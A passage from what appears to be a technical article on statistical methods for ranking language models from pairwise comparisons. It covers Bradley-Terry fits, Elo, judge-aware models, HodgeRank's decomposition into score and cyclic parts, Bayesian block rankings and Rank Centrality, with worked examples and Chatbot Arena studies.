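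When every pair has the same number of verdicts, the Bradley-Terry order always matches the order of total wins. This is because a higher score means more expected wins against the same opponents, and the fit makes each model's expected wins equal its actual wins. In the example, the totals are 190 for B, 175 for C, 170 for A and 65 for D. An evaluator who wants only the order from a balanced round robin can therefore count wins. But a Condorcet winner with narrow victories can finish below a model that beats fewer opponents by larger margins.

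A likelihood-ratio test can check the fit by comparing Bradley-Terry with a model in which all six pairs keep their observed win rates. The statistic is 38, with three degrees of freedom because Bradley-Terry fits the six rates with three free scores. If Bradley-Terry were correct, a value this large would occur in about three of every 100 million data sets. An evaluator can't detect the poor fit from the scores alone, so the test has to be run separately.

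### How the match schedule changes the order

Suppose the evaluator collects ten times as many verdicts on one pair and its win rate stays the same. Nothing has changed about how good the models are, but the scores move:

| Pair with 1,000 verdicts | A | B | C | D | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 208 | 246 | 217 | 0 | B, C, A, D |
| A and B | 253 | 201 | 218 | 0 | A, C, B, D |
| B and C | 211 | 299 | 174 | 0 | B, A, C, D |
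| A and C | 198 | 246 | 228 | 0 | B, C, A, D |

With extra verdicts on A and B, B falls from first to third. A's fitted win rate against B rises from 45% to 57%, much closer to the observed 60%. But B's fitted win rate against C drops to 48%, although B won 70% of the verdicts between them.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, explain what the fit is doing. They prove that maximising the Bradley-Terry likelihood is equivalent to minimising a weighted distance between the true preferences and the fitted ones. Applied to counts of verdicts, the quantity to minimise is

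Σ over pairs of n(i, j) · D(observed win rate, fitted win rate)

where D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two rates match and grows as they separate. The fit is a projection: of all the sets of win rates that Bradley-Terry can produce, it picks the one nearest to the data.

The weights n(i, j) come from the schedule. If some set of scores matches every win rate, the distance is zero under any weights, so the schedule affects only sampling noise. If no set does, errors on pairs with more verdicts have more weight, and the fit moves towards the win rates of those pairs. Collecting more verdicts in the same proportions only gives a more precise estimate of the scores that fit best under those weights.

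When the data are margins instead of wins and losses and the schedule is balanced, least-squares scores capture the part of the results that scores can explain and leave out the cyclic part. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024) separates average margins into these two parts. In one of its examples, item 1 beats item 2 by α + β, item 2 beats item 3 by α + β, and item 1 beats item 3 by 2α − β. A balanced least-squares fit spaces the three items α apart, whatever the value of β. If β is greater than 2α, item 3 beats item 1 and the results form a cycle, but the fitted scores are the same.

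Okahara and colleagues point out that this doesn't carry over to wins and losses, because the logistic function distorts the scale before the projection. Even a balanced schedule may then fail to recover the score part. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) describes an alternative that fits scores to the log-odds by least squares and counts each pair once. The extra A-B verdicts would not change these scores. The order in the running example is still B, C, A, D, but C's lead over A is 32 points instead of 9. The drawback is that a pair with ten verdicts has as much influence as one with a thousand. Chatbot Arena also corrects for uneven numbers of verdicts per pair, but does so by reweighting votes.

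An uneven schedule can reverse two competitors even if the data contain no cycle. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, construct five players whose win rates meet the strong transitivity condition, so their true order is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Only four pairs ever meet, all equally often:

- Player 1 beats player 2 in 99% of games.
- Player 2 beats player 4 in 70%.
- Player 3 beats player 5 in 99%.
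- Player 4 beats player 5 in 51%.

Player 3 gets a high score because it almost always beats player 5. Player 2 would beat player 5 just as often but never plays it, and its 70% win rate against player 4 raises its score much less. With unlimited data, Bradley-Terry ranks player 3 above player 2 and predicts that player 3 would win 98% of their games, when player 2 would actually win 60%. Confidence intervals don't solve the problem, because they measure only sampling error. In a simulation with 10,000 games, Tang and colleagues found that the ranking could be wrong even among players whose intervals were clearly separated.

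They also prove that the Bradley-Terry order matches the order of average win rates even when some players play more often than others, provided that everyone draws opponents from the same mix. Real schedules often break this condition. In a set of 1.49 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 models, which they call LLM Arena, the correlation between the scores of the two models in a match was 0.37, so strong models tended to meet other strong models.

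### Elo updates and the order of verdicts

Elo starts all models at the same rating and changes two ratings after each verdict. If i and j have ratings R(i) and R(j), the expected result for i is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(j) − R(i))/400))

and the new rating is R(i) + K · (result − E), where the result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Model j loses whatever i gains. The constant K sets the size of the steps, usually between 10 and 40. With K = 32, a model rated 1200 gains about 8 points for beating one rated 1000 and loses about 24 if it is beaten.

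Elo ratings stop drifting when each model's results match its expected results on average, which is also the condition for the best Bradley-Terry fit. Tang and colleagues describe Elo as online gradient descent on the Bradley-Terry likelihood, because each verdict moves the ratings a small step in the direction that would have made that verdict more probable. With small steps and many verdicts, Elo ratings stay near the Bradley-Terry scores for the same schedule and depend on the schedule in the same way.

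The steps also make the outcome depend on the order of the verdicts. Three models starting at 1000 with K = 32 are enough to show this:

| Verdict | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 1016.00 | 984.00 | 1000.00 |
| B beats C | 1016.00 | 1000.74 | 983.26 |
| C beats A | 998.50 | 1000.74 | 1000.77 |

C finishes first. If the same three verdicts are reordered to end with "A beats B", A finishes first, and if they end with "B beats C", B does. The winner of the last game always finishes first because it starts that game with the lower rating and gains more than 16 points.

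A lead of 0.03 points is trivial, but the same problem is larger in long sequences of verdicts. For small steps, the standard deviation of the gap between two settled ratings is about √(173.7K), or 75 points for K = 32 and 26 points for K = 4. In the running example, A trails B by only 38 points in the Bradley-Terry fit, so a single run of Elo with K = 32 would often rank A above B, contrary to that fit. A smaller K reduces the noise but makes new models take longer to reach their level.

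This responsiveness is useful for rating chess players, whose strength changes. A fixed version of a language model doesn't improve with practice, so there is no reason to give recent verdicts extra weight. When all the verdicts are available, fitting them together with Bradley-Terry avoids the dependence on order.

### Rating algorithms on language-model data

Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Unraveled*, compared four ways of combining human verdicts on language models. Besides Elo and Bradley-Terry, they tried Glicko, a relative of Elo that also tracks each rating's uncertainty, and a Markov chain method based on a random walk between models. One of their data sets had 244,978 Chatbot Arena match-ups between 57 models, with 954 to 30,416 per model. The other, SLAM, had 2,858 match-ups between 11 models, spread nearly evenly.

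The first measure is how often the final ranking keeps the order A, B, C when model A beats B and B beats C. The second is an F1 score, from 0 to 1, for how well each method predicted wins in the held-out quarter of the data.

| Method | Order kept, Arena | Order kept, SLAM | F1, Arena | F1, SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 77% | 57% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Elo | 68% | 53% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
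| Glicko | 57% | 53% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51% | 52% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

The methods barely differ on SLAM, as expected, because an even schedule keeps rankings close to the order of win rates. The shares in the SLAM column are probably low because the data set has only about 52 match-ups per pair, so chance decides many of the majorities. The choice of method matters more on the uneven Arena data, where the Spearman correlation between the Bradley-Terry and Glicko rankings was only 0.81.

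Daynauth and colleagues advise against Elo for language models because its results varied so much with K and with the order of the matches. The best K was below the usual 32. When they averaged Elo ratings over 10,000 shuffles of the SLAM matches and then repeated the procedure, two models still changed places. Averaging over that many shuffles should reduce the noise from match order to about a point, so the two models were probably almost level.

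They recommend Bradley-Terry for small data sets and for large, balanced ones, and Glicko for large, uneven ones. The evidence for Glicko is weaker. It rests on Bradley-Terry's lower F1 score on the Arena data, which they attribute to Bradley-Terry overestimating strong models such as GPT-4-Turbo. But the best Bradley-Terry fit makes each model's expected wins equal its observed wins, so it shouldn't greatly overestimate a model's total on a random quarter of the same data. The low F1 score may come from how they fitted the model or calculated the score. Glicko also preserved far fewer orders than Bradley-Terry on the same data.

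### A poor fit can still predict well

Tang and colleagues tested whether the Bradley-Terry model holds for eight data sets, seven from games and sports and one from Chatbot Arena. They split each data set at random, fitted scores to one half, and added those scores as extra inputs to a Bradley-Terry fit on the other half. If the model were correct, the extra inputs would improve the fit no more than expected by chance. Tang and colleagues rejected the model for all eight data sets.

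Tang and colleagues rejected Bradley-Terry for LLM Arena with a p-value of 0.001, but only after a test with the standard inputs did not reject it and they switched to inputs that can pick up cycles. This is weaker evidence than a rejection from a single planned test, and a test on 1.49 million votes can detect a very small misfit. A further test, which used the running Elo ratings as inputs, rejected Bradley-Terry much more firmly. However, that test assumes that scores stay constant, so changes over time in the voters or their prompts could also explain the rejection.

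Daynauth and colleagues, by contrast, applied an older test by Kendall and Smith to both of their data sets and found no significant inconsistency. That test counts cycles among sets of three, so it can't detect soft intransitivity. In *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, Singh and Davidov (2026) report that their tests for data with margins detect misfit much more often than the Kendall-Smith test when the number of items is fixed. Singh and Davidov also find that violations of the single-score assumption are common, although few analysts check for them. Finding no significant inconsistency with the Kendall-Smith test is therefore only weak evidence that a single score per system fits the data.

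The rejected model still predicted well. Tang and colleagues had each method predict every result from the earlier ones and measured its average loss, −ln(q), where q is the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% gives a loss of 0.693. The simplest method they compared with Elo, "pair win rates", starts each pair at 50% and predicts each match from earlier matches between the same two players.

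| Data set | Players | Games per player | Loss, Elo | Loss, pair win rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 22,056 | 39 | 0.5713 | 0.6753 |
| Tennis | 7,245 | 53 | 0.6242 | 0.6820 |
| Scrabble | 15,374 | 201 | 0.6730 | 0.6894 |
| Hearthstone | 27 | 4,626 | 0.6898 | 0.6853 |
| LLM Arena | 129 | 23,157 | 0.6607 | 0.6619 |

The total loss has two parts. The first is the error that would remain with the model's best settings. It is larger for Elo than for a model that learns a separate win rate for each pair, because Elo allows only one score per player. The second, called regret, is the extra loss from learning those settings as the games arrive. Elo's average regret is at most proportional to √(N/T) for N players and T games, even if Bradley-Terry is wrong. Learning a win rate for each pair requires N(N − 1)/2 numbers instead of N.

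When data are sparse, regret accounts for most of the prediction error. Most pairs of StarCraft players have never met, so the estimated win rate for each of those pairs is still the starting guess, while Elo can compare the players through shared opponents. A win rate from 20 verdicts has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so scores whose predictions are off by five percentage points can easily be more accurate. With enough data, regret shrinks and the more flexible method can predict better, as it did on Hearthstone, where the 27 "players" are types of card deck.

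Sparse data can't be the whole explanation for LLM Arena, which has more games per player than any other data set in the table. Tang and colleagues treat it as a special case. They also fitted a method that gives each model several numbers and can represent cycles. Even with the settings that turned out best in hindsight, it predicted hardly better than Bradley-Terry. One score per model therefore captured most of what was predictable about those votes, and the departure from Bradley-Terry that the tests detected was small.

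Good prediction is some evidence that a ranking is correct. In simulations with random matchmaking, methods that predicted better put more pairs in the right order. But a low loss shows only that a method predicts the kinds of matches that were played, and Tang and colleagues warn against trusting the order under arbitrary matchmaking. In their five-player example, Bradley-Terry predicts all four scheduled pairs perfectly but reverses the order of players 2 and 3, who never play each other.

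### Judges who differ in reliability

Standard Bradley-Terry also assumes that all judges respond equally strongly to a difference in quality. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, drop this assumption. In their version, judge k prefers i to j with probability

logistic( γ(k) · (s(i) − s(j)) )

where γ(k), which must be positive, measures how sharply that judge distinguishes between models. A γ near zero means the verdicts are close to coin tosses. The fit estimates the scores and all the γ values together, without any correct answers. In one panel of eight language-model judges, the estimates ranged from 0.046 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 to 3.5 for Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo. For two models whose scores differ by 0.5, the first judge would prefer the better one 51% of the time and the second 85%.

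Pooling such judges can create soft intransitivity even if they all agree on the ranking. Suppose half the verdicts come from a judge with γ = 2 and half from one who guesses, and three models have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Each model beats the one ranked just below it in 69% of the pooled verdicts. Adding the log-odds predicts that the first model beats the last 83% of the time, but it actually does so 74% of the time. In simulations by Xu, Tan and colleagues, more data narrowed standard Bradley-Terry's confidence intervals around biased scores, so the intervals contained the true values less often. The intervals from the judge-aware version contained them about 95% of the time, as they should.

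They also had ten language models judge pairs of answers from an early Chatbot Arena data set. Allowing for differences between the judges moved GPT-4 from third to first and raised the Spearman correlation with a ranking from human votes from 0.970 to 0.996. GPT-4's lead over Claude-v1 was much smaller than the uncertainty in their scores, which were 0.728 and 0.725 with confidence intervals extending about 0.21 either side. Ties counted as half-wins, and removing them hardly changed the results.

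A judge's γ measures how strongly the judge follows the ranking that the fit infers from the whole panel, which may differ from how often the judge is right. If most judges favour long answers, a judge that strongly favours them can get a high γ. Xu, Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out such shared biases because it assumes independent errors, and that it gives each judge a single γ across all kinds of task. The model also gives all judges the same underlying order of models. The 100 judges who could have produced the four-model table hold conflicting rankings of A, B and C, so no γ values would let one set of scores reproduce their verdicts.

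## Measuring how much of the data is cyclic with HodgeRank

Fitted scores don't show how much of the data they leave unexplained. Counting cycles is quick but ignores margins. HodgeRank, a least-squares method from Jiang and colleagues, measures the part of the pairwise results that no set of scores can reproduce.

### Counting cyclic triples

If there are no ties, any three models either form a cycle or include one model that beats the other two. A model that beats w opponents is the top model in w(w − 1)/2 triples, so adding up this number over all models gives the number of triples without a cycle. In the running example, A, B and C each beat two opponents and D beats none, so three of the four triples have no cycle and the remaining one is a cycle.

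The Kendall-Smith test compares such a count with the number expected if a coin toss decided each comparison, which is a quarter of all triples. Four equal models would produce one cycle on average, the same number as in the example. An evaluator therefore learns very little from the count here, because it treats C's 55-45 win over A the same as C's 90-10 win over D. Okahara and colleagues add that such counts do not necessarily rise as preferences become less transitive.

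The next check is whether chance could explain the cycle. The cycle is real only if all three majorities are real, so the evidence for it is only as strong as the evidence for the narrowest majority. With 100 verdicts on a pair, the standard error is about five verdicts. B's 70-30 win over C is four standard errors from even, A's 60-40 win over B is two, and C's 55-45 win over A is one.

If C kept winning 55% of the time, the evaluator would need about 385 verdicts on that pair to establish its lead at the 95% level. But if C's true win rate is 55%, the observed rate will be lower about half the time, and 385 verdicts will then be too few. About 780 verdicts would give an 80% chance of establishing the lead.

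### Pairwise results as flows on a graph

HodgeRank represents the comparisons as a graph, with a point for each model and a line between any two models that have been compared. Each line carries a flow Y(i, j), which is i's lead over j. The simplest measure of this lead is i's win rate against j minus j's win rate against i. A's 60-40 result against B gives A a lead of 0.20, and B's lead over A is −0.20. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026), which implements the method for reasoning models, includes ties in the total number of verdicts, so ties shrink the lead.

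If scores explained everything, each lead would equal s(i) − s(j), and the leads around any loop would add up to zero. HodgeRank looks for the scores that come closest to this by minimising

Σ over pairs of n(i, j) · (s(i) − s(j) − Y(i, j))²

where n(i, j) is the number of verdicts on the pair. At the minimum, each model satisfies a linear equation:

Σ over j of n(i, j) · (s(i) − s(j)) = Σ over j of n(i, j) · Y(i, j)

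In words, a model's predicted leads have the same weighted total as its observed leads. Solving these equations takes time at most proportional to the cube of the number of models. As in Bradley-Terry, only differences between scores matter, so the scores here are set to sum to zero.

Subtracting the score differences from the observed leads gives the cyclic remainder. For each model, the weighted remainders add up to zero, so its unexplained gains against some opponents cancel its unexplained losses against others. The remainder therefore can't affect any model's score.

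### Splitting the four-model results

In a balanced round robin, a model's score is the sum of its leads divided by the number of models. A's leads are 0.20 over B, −0.10 over C and 0.30 over D, so its score is 0.40/4 = 0.10. The other scores are 0.20 for B, 0.125 for C and −0.425 for D.

| Pair | Observed lead | Difference in scores | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.30 |
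| B over C | 0.40 | 0.075 | 0.325 |
| C over A | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.075 |
| A over D | 0.30 | 0.525 | −0.225 |
| B over D | 0.60 | 0.625 | −0.025 |
| C over D | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Sum of squares | 1.30 | 0.985 | 0.315 |

The scores account for 0.985 of the squared total of 1.30, and the cyclic remainder accounts for the other 0.315, or 24%. If one set of scores fit these leads, sampling noise alone would leave a remainder of about 0.024. The actual remainder is 13 times as large, so the evaluator can reject a single scale, just as the likelihood-ratio test rejected the Bradley-Terry model.

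The cycle itself is still unproven. If A had beaten C 55-45 instead, the data would contain no cycle and A would be a Condorcet winner, yet the "cyclic" share would still be 23%. This is because the remainder also includes soft intransitivity, which the sums around each triple make visible. Jiang and colleagues call such a sum the curl:

| Triple | Sum of leads around it | Curl | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
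| A, B, C | 0.20 + 0.40 + 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| A, B, D | 0.20 + 0.60 − 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| B, C, D | 0.40 + 0.80 − 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| C, A, D | 0.10 + 0.30 − 0.80 | −0.40 | 0.16 |

In a balanced round robin, the sum of the squared curls equals the number of models times the squared remainder, here 4 × 0.315 = 1.26. The cyclic triple A, B, C contributes 39% of this sum. The other 61% comes from triples in which the winners are consistent with a ranking.

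### The link to Borda counts

When the schedule is balanced, HodgeRank orders the models as a Borda count would. In this eighteenth-century voting method, each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it. If 100 judges, each with a consistent ranking, had produced the four-model table, each model's Borda points would equal its total wins. A model's HodgeRank score is twice its total wins minus its 300 verdicts, all divided by 400.

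Jiang and colleagues show that HodgeRank and Borda agree whenever every voter ranks every candidate, and they present HodgeRank as an extension of Borda to data with missing pairs. Bradley-Terry also ranks by total wins in a balanced round robin, so all three methods return the same order there. The reason to run HodgeRank on such data is that it also measures the remainder, the cyclic part of the data that the scores cannot explain. On an uneven schedule, the weights n(i, j) give the pairs that met most often more influence on the scores, much as in a Bradley-Terry fit.

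### Why the parts are orthogonal

The full method also divides the remainder into local cycles, which pass through three models that have all met, and long cycles, which no such triple can detect. Lim (2015), in *Hodge Laplacians on Graphs*, explains the split using only matrices. Put the leads in a column Y with one entry per pair, and define two matrices:

- G has a row for each pair, with +1 for the first model, −1 for the second and 0 elsewhere. Gs is then the column of score differences.
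- C has a row for each triple whose three pairs have all met. It adds up the leads around the triple, so CY is the column of curls.

Score differences around a triple always cancel, since (s(i) − s(j)) + (s(j) − s(k)) + (s(k) − s(i)) = 0. Therefore CG = 0, and Lim shows that the whole decomposition follows from this equation:

Y = Gs + Cᵀφ + h

Here φ gives each triple a strength, and Cᵀφ adds up the resulting local cycles. The last term, h, is the long-cycle or harmonic part. It satisfies Gᵀh = 0, so it gives no model a net advantage, and Ch = 0, so its curl is zero on every triple.

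Two columns are orthogonal if the products of their matching entries add up to zero. For the score part and the local cycles, this sum is (Gs)ᵀCᵀφ = (CGs)ᵀφ, which is zero because CG = 0. The harmonic part is orthogonal to the score part because Gᵀh = 0 and to the local cycles because Ch = 0. The squared sizes of the three parts therefore add up to the squared size of Y, as in Pythagoras's theorem, and an evaluator can report each as a share of that total. If pairs have unequal numbers of verdicts, the same argument works with each product weighted by n(i, j).

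### A ring of four models

Suppose the evaluator had compared only A with B, B with C, C with D, and D with A. No three of these models have all been compared with each other, so there are no triples to check and any remainder must be harmonic. The leads around the ring add up to 0.20 + 0.40 + 0.80 − 0.30 = 1.10. Least squares spreads this total evenly, leaving 0.275 on each pair, so the harmonic share is 33%.

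The resulting order is B, A, C, D, although A beat B. The order A, B, C, D would have agreed with all four results, so a large harmonic part doesn't prove that the wins form a cycle. They would form a cycle if each model beat the next one around the ring 60-40. All four scores would then be zero, and the results would be entirely harmonic.

Also comparing A with C would split the ring into two triples and turn the harmonic part into local cycles. A complete round robin never has a harmonic part. Jiang and colleagues expect a harmonic part to be rare in practice, because it can occur only when the schedule is neither very sparse nor very dense.

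If every model is compared only with a single fixed baseline, the comparisons contain no loops, so the scores fit the data perfectly and the cyclic share is zero, regardless of how the models actually compare with each other.

In a round robin, all cycles count as local because every pair is compared, so local cycles can include items far apart in the ranking. In the example, B, C and D have a curl of 0.60 even though D is far below the other two. We therefore can't apply Jiang and colleagues' suggestion that, if local cycles dominate, the order of distant items is reliable and only the order of close neighbours is in doubt.

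The "relative curl" is a better guide to which positions to trust. It is a triple's curl divided by three times the score difference between two of the triple's models. If its absolute value is above 1, the cyclic effect on that pair is larger than the gap between their scores. In the example, every relative curl for a pair among A, B and C is above 1.6, and none for a pair that includes D is above 0.4. The data therefore support D's last place but not the order of the other three.

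Jiang and colleagues tried this on six films from Netflix's ratings data. Only two relative curls exceeded 1, and both involved the order of *Witness* and *October Sky*, which also differed between ranking methods.

### Win-rate differences or log-odds

To judge a Bradley-Terry fit, an evaluator should measure each system's lead over another in log-odds, because the remainder is then zero exactly when the model can reproduce every observed win rate.

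Win-rate differences can leave a remainder even when Bradley-Terry is correct, because win rates can't exceed 100%. Suppose one model beats a second 95.3% of the time and the second beats a third equally often. Bradley-Terry then predicts that the first beats the third 99.8% of the time. If it does, the win-rate differences are 0.905, 0.905 and 0.995, and the third is far less than the sum of the first two. HodgeRank would classify 8% of these results as cyclic using win-rate differences, but none using log-odds.

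The choice of scale hardly matters in the running example. The squared log-odds add up to 8.06, of which 2.03 (25%) is cyclic. Noise alone would produce a cyclic part of about 0.17. The order of the models is the same, but B, C and D have a larger curl than A, B and C (1.66 against 1.45), because log-odds give more weight to C's 90-10 win over D.

With 100 verdicts, the standard error of the log-odds is about 0.20 for a near-even pair and 0.33 for a 90-10 result, so the pairs with the largest leads tend to be the noisiest. A 100-0 result gives infinite log-odds unless the evaluator adjusts it, usually by adding half a win to each side.

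### Interpreting a large remainder

Jiang and colleagues describe the size of the remainder as a certificate of the ranking's reliability. If it is small, the scores account for most of the results. If it is large, they see no reason to treat the score part as more informative than the cyclic part. An evaluator who finds a large remainder can say that one set of scores, on the chosen scale, leaves out much of the data, but would need to test a cycle's weakest link separately before claiming a hard cycle. The evaluator also can't tell from the remainder what caused it, which could be conflicting criteria, sampling noise, or a pool of judges who agree on the order but differ in reliability.

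Data with a small remainder can still contain a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 52-48, and all three beat D 90-10. The cyclic share is then only 0.25%, but no ranking of A, B and C agrees with all three results between them.

No single threshold separates good data from bad, partly because noise doesn't divide evenly between the parts. In a balanced round robin of N models, about (N − 2)/N of the squared noise ends up in the cyclic part, which is half for four models and 90% for 20. If the true win-rate differences among 20 models fit one set of scores perfectly and a typical result is 60-40, noise alone produces an expected cyclic share of about 17% with 100 verdicts per pair and about 2% with 1,000.

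The share also depends on how one measures a lead. Using the same ratings of the six films, Jiang and colleagues report cyclicity ratios of 0.30 for plain preferences, 0.77 for differences in star ratings and 1.15 for ratios of star ratings. They define the ratio as a share of the total, which can't exceed 1, so the last figure must come from another calculation, perhaps dividing by the score part.

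Huang and colleagues, whose study of paraphrased prompts was discussed earlier, treat a cyclic share of 20% as a warning sign. With their 20 models and 50 verdicts per pair in each subject category, noise alone could push the share past 20% if the models were closely matched. A safer method is to simulate many data sets from the fitted scores, with the same number of verdicts on each pair, and check how often the simulated share is at least as large as the share in the real data.

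### Cyclic shares in language-model data

Few studies have applied the Hodge split to real language model comparisons. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) ran the simulation test on an early set of Chatbot Arena votes. It used the log-odds from 15,001 votes with a clear winner, covering 32 models and 74 of their 496 possible pairs. The cyclic share was larger than expected from 2,000 simulations of the fitted Bradley-Terry model (p = 0.008). This was also true when only pairs with at least 50 votes (p = 0.046) or at least 200 votes (p = 0.008) were included.

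This supports Tang and colleagues' rejection of Bradley-Terry on a much larger set of Arena votes. In the paper's theory, such cycles arise when judges attend to only some features of the answers, but the paper acknowledges that other mechanisms could produce the same result. A statistically significant result also doesn't mean the cyclic part is large enough to matter for the ranking.

Xu and colleagues' win rates for GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, the earlier example of soft intransitivity, have a cyclic share of 0.8% on log-odds, compared with 25% in the running example. If we treat the judgments on the 805 prompts as independent choices of one answer over the other, the curl is about 1.5 standard errors from zero, so chance could explain it. Three models are too few to represent a leaderboard.

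Other work on language models mostly mentions the split or uses it as one check among several. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) lists it, along with triple counts, among the classical diagnostics that don't require a model of how the verdicts arise. Huang and colleagues combine it with three other checks and report how many subject categories had warnings.

### A Bayesian version that ranks in blocks

HodgeRank gives a single estimate of the cyclic part, with no measure of uncertainty. Okahara and colleagues instead build HodgeRank's split into a Bayesian version of Bradley-Terry, where each pair's log-odds are the sum of a score difference and a cyclic term. Fitting this model gives a probability distribution for both terms.

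The difficulty is the number of possible cycles. N models have (N − 1)(N − 2)/2 independent cyclic terms, which is 3 for four models and 171 for 20. Okahara and colleagues give these terms a horseshoe prior, which pulls most of them close to zero but leaves those with strong support almost unchanged. Their statistical model can therefore stay close to Bradley-Terry when the data are transitive.

Each draw from the fitted distribution is a complete set of win probabilities. The share of draws that satisfy weak stochastic transitivity is the probability that some order, possibly with ties, fits all the pairs. When that probability is low, the method can still rank the models in blocks, leaving models within a block unordered. Every model in a higher block must beat every model in a lower one with a probability above a threshold, which Okahara and colleagues choose to keep the expected share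 of wrong claims below a target.

A simplified version for the running example treats each pair separately and starts with all win rates equally likely. The probability is then 98% that A really beats B, almost 100% that B beats C and 84% that C beats A. Each of the three beats D with a probability above 99%. With a threshold of 95%, the ranking puts A, B and C in one block and D in a block below. A can't be in a block above B and C because there is no good evidence that it beats C.

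A companion graph shows every individual result that passes the threshold, whether or not they fit an order. Here it would include A over B and B over C. Lowering the threshold to 80% would add C over A and complete the cycle.

In simulations with ten competitors and 20 comparisons per pair, the new method's 95% intervals for the pairwise log-odds contained the true values 93% of the time, compared with 36% for a Bayesian Bradley-Terry model without cyclic terms. The two were much closer on the score part, at 95% and 92%, so leaving out cycles mainly harmed predictions for individual pairs. The test favoured the new method, because Okahara and colleagues generated the data from an extended version of their own model and included large cyclic parts.

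The real data concern animals. In the model fitted to 10,693 fights among ten canaries, scores accounted for 57% of the squared log-odds and cycles for 43%, and no draw from the fitted distribution was compatible with any order. With a target of 0.1% wrong claims, all ten birds were in one block. Relaxing the target to 1.3% separated only one bird, at the bottom. For 503 interactions among nine guanacos, the probability that an order exists was 0.63. The only male ranked last at every threshold, but the finer distinctions among the females had little support and changed with the choice of prior.

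The canary analysis also included two traits that might explain who wins. Sex is a property of each bird, so a difference in sex can affect only the score part. Being mates is a property of a pair, so it can contribute to cycles. Together the traits explained 82% of the score part and 34% of the cyclic part. Average answer length is likewise a property of each language model, so if it has a linear effect on log-odds, adjusting for it can change the scores but can't remove any of the cyclic part.

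Okahara and colleagues list computing time as a limitation. A leaderboard of 100 AI models would have 4,851 cyclic terms, and the time for each update grows roughly with the cube of that number. Pairs that have never been compared are another problem, since the statistical model can only extrapolate their win rates.

### Filtering contradictory comparisons

Before fitting any scores, Huang and colleagues apply the filter described earlier, which keeps the half of the round robins with the fewest cycles in each subject category.

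The table restates the average gains reported earlier as distances from Chatbot Arena's ranking, where 0 means the same order and 1 means the reverse. It adds a "most wins" column for unfiltered rankings that order models by how many opponents they beat. The other two columns use Bradley-Terry scores.

| Judge | Filtered | Unfiltered | Unfiltered, most wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.056 | 0.068 | 0.065 |
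| M-Prometheus-14B | 0.070 | 0.083 | 0.074 |

With M-Prometheus, changing the ranking method achieved about two-thirds of the improvement from filtering. The gains were also concentrated in a few categories. With GPT-5, extraction and writing accounted for almost all of the average improvement, and the humanities ranking got worse. With M-Prometheus, extraction alone accounted for more than half. Chatbot Arena has no extraction category, so Huang and colleagues used its instruction-following ranking as a substitute. The largest gains therefore depend partly on how closely an instruction-following ranking matches an extraction ranking.

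Having fewer cycles wasn't enough to make a ranking accurate. Huang and colleagues also generated repeated answers to the original questions, without paraphrasing them, and applied the same filter. The average distance was about 0.12 for both judges, much worse than with paraphrases, even though paraphrasing usually increased the number of cycles and ties. They suggest that paraphrasing exposes close contests that random variation in the answers would otherwise turn into clear wins.

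They also give a theoretical argument for filtering. Suppose the models have a true order and each verdict is independently correct with the same probability, above one half. Keeping only round robins without cycles then halves the number needed for majority votes to recover the whole order, though the evaluator may have to collect many more to get that number. The result also assumes that a true order exists. If preferences are cyclic, the filter would exclude every round robin that records the cycle accurately, because it keeps only those that fit an order.

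Whether the filter hides a cycle depends on where the cycle arises. If the judge ranks the models consistently on each prompt but differently across prompts, like Condorcet's voters, no single round robin contains a cycle. The filter then removes nothing, and the pooled results can still contain a cycle.

Cycles within a prompt are more vulnerable to filtering. Suppose a judge who weighs several criteria ranks three models in the order A, B, C on 40 prompts and gives a genuine cycle on 60, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Over all 100 prompts, C beats A 60-40. Keeping the 50 prompts with the fewest cycles leaves the 40 consistent ones and ten others, so A beats C 40-10. A becomes a Condorcet winner because the filter removed most of the prompts on which it lost to C.

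Checks on the filtered data wouldn't reveal this, because removing cyclic round robins tends to improve the Bradley-Terry fit whether the cycles are errors or real preferences. With GPT-5 as judge, for example, filtering reduced the number of categories with at least two warnings of a poor fit from two to zero. Huang and colleagues recommend reporting any warnings that remain and using a richer model if the cyclic part is important. An evaluator should also report the cyclic share before filtering and the number of round robins discarded.

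## Ranking with a random walk: Rank Centrality

On a balanced schedule, Bradley-Terry and HodgeRank both rank models by total wins, so a win over the weakest model counts as much as a win over the strongest. Rank Centrality (Negahban, Oh and Shah, 2012) gives more credit for beating strong opponents. It uses the same idea as PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages.

Rank Centrality scores models using a random walk between them. At each step, the walker moves to an opponent of the current model with probability proportional to that opponent's win rate against it, and otherwise stays put. The walker is more likely to move to a model that usually beats the current one, so it spends more time on strong models. A model's score is the share of time the walker spends on it in the long run.

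### The transition matrix

Let r(i, j) be i's observed win rate against j, and let d be the largest number of opponents any model has. The probability of moving from i to j in one step is

P(i, j) = r(j, i) / d

if the two models have met, and zero if they haven't. The probability of staying on i is 1 minus the sum of these probabilities. Dividing by d keeps that sum from exceeding 1. A larger d would slow the walk down without changing the scores.

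In the long run, the walker must leave each model as often as it arrives. If π(i) is model i's share of the time, then

π(i) · Σ over j of r(j, i) = Σ over j of π(j) · r(i, j)

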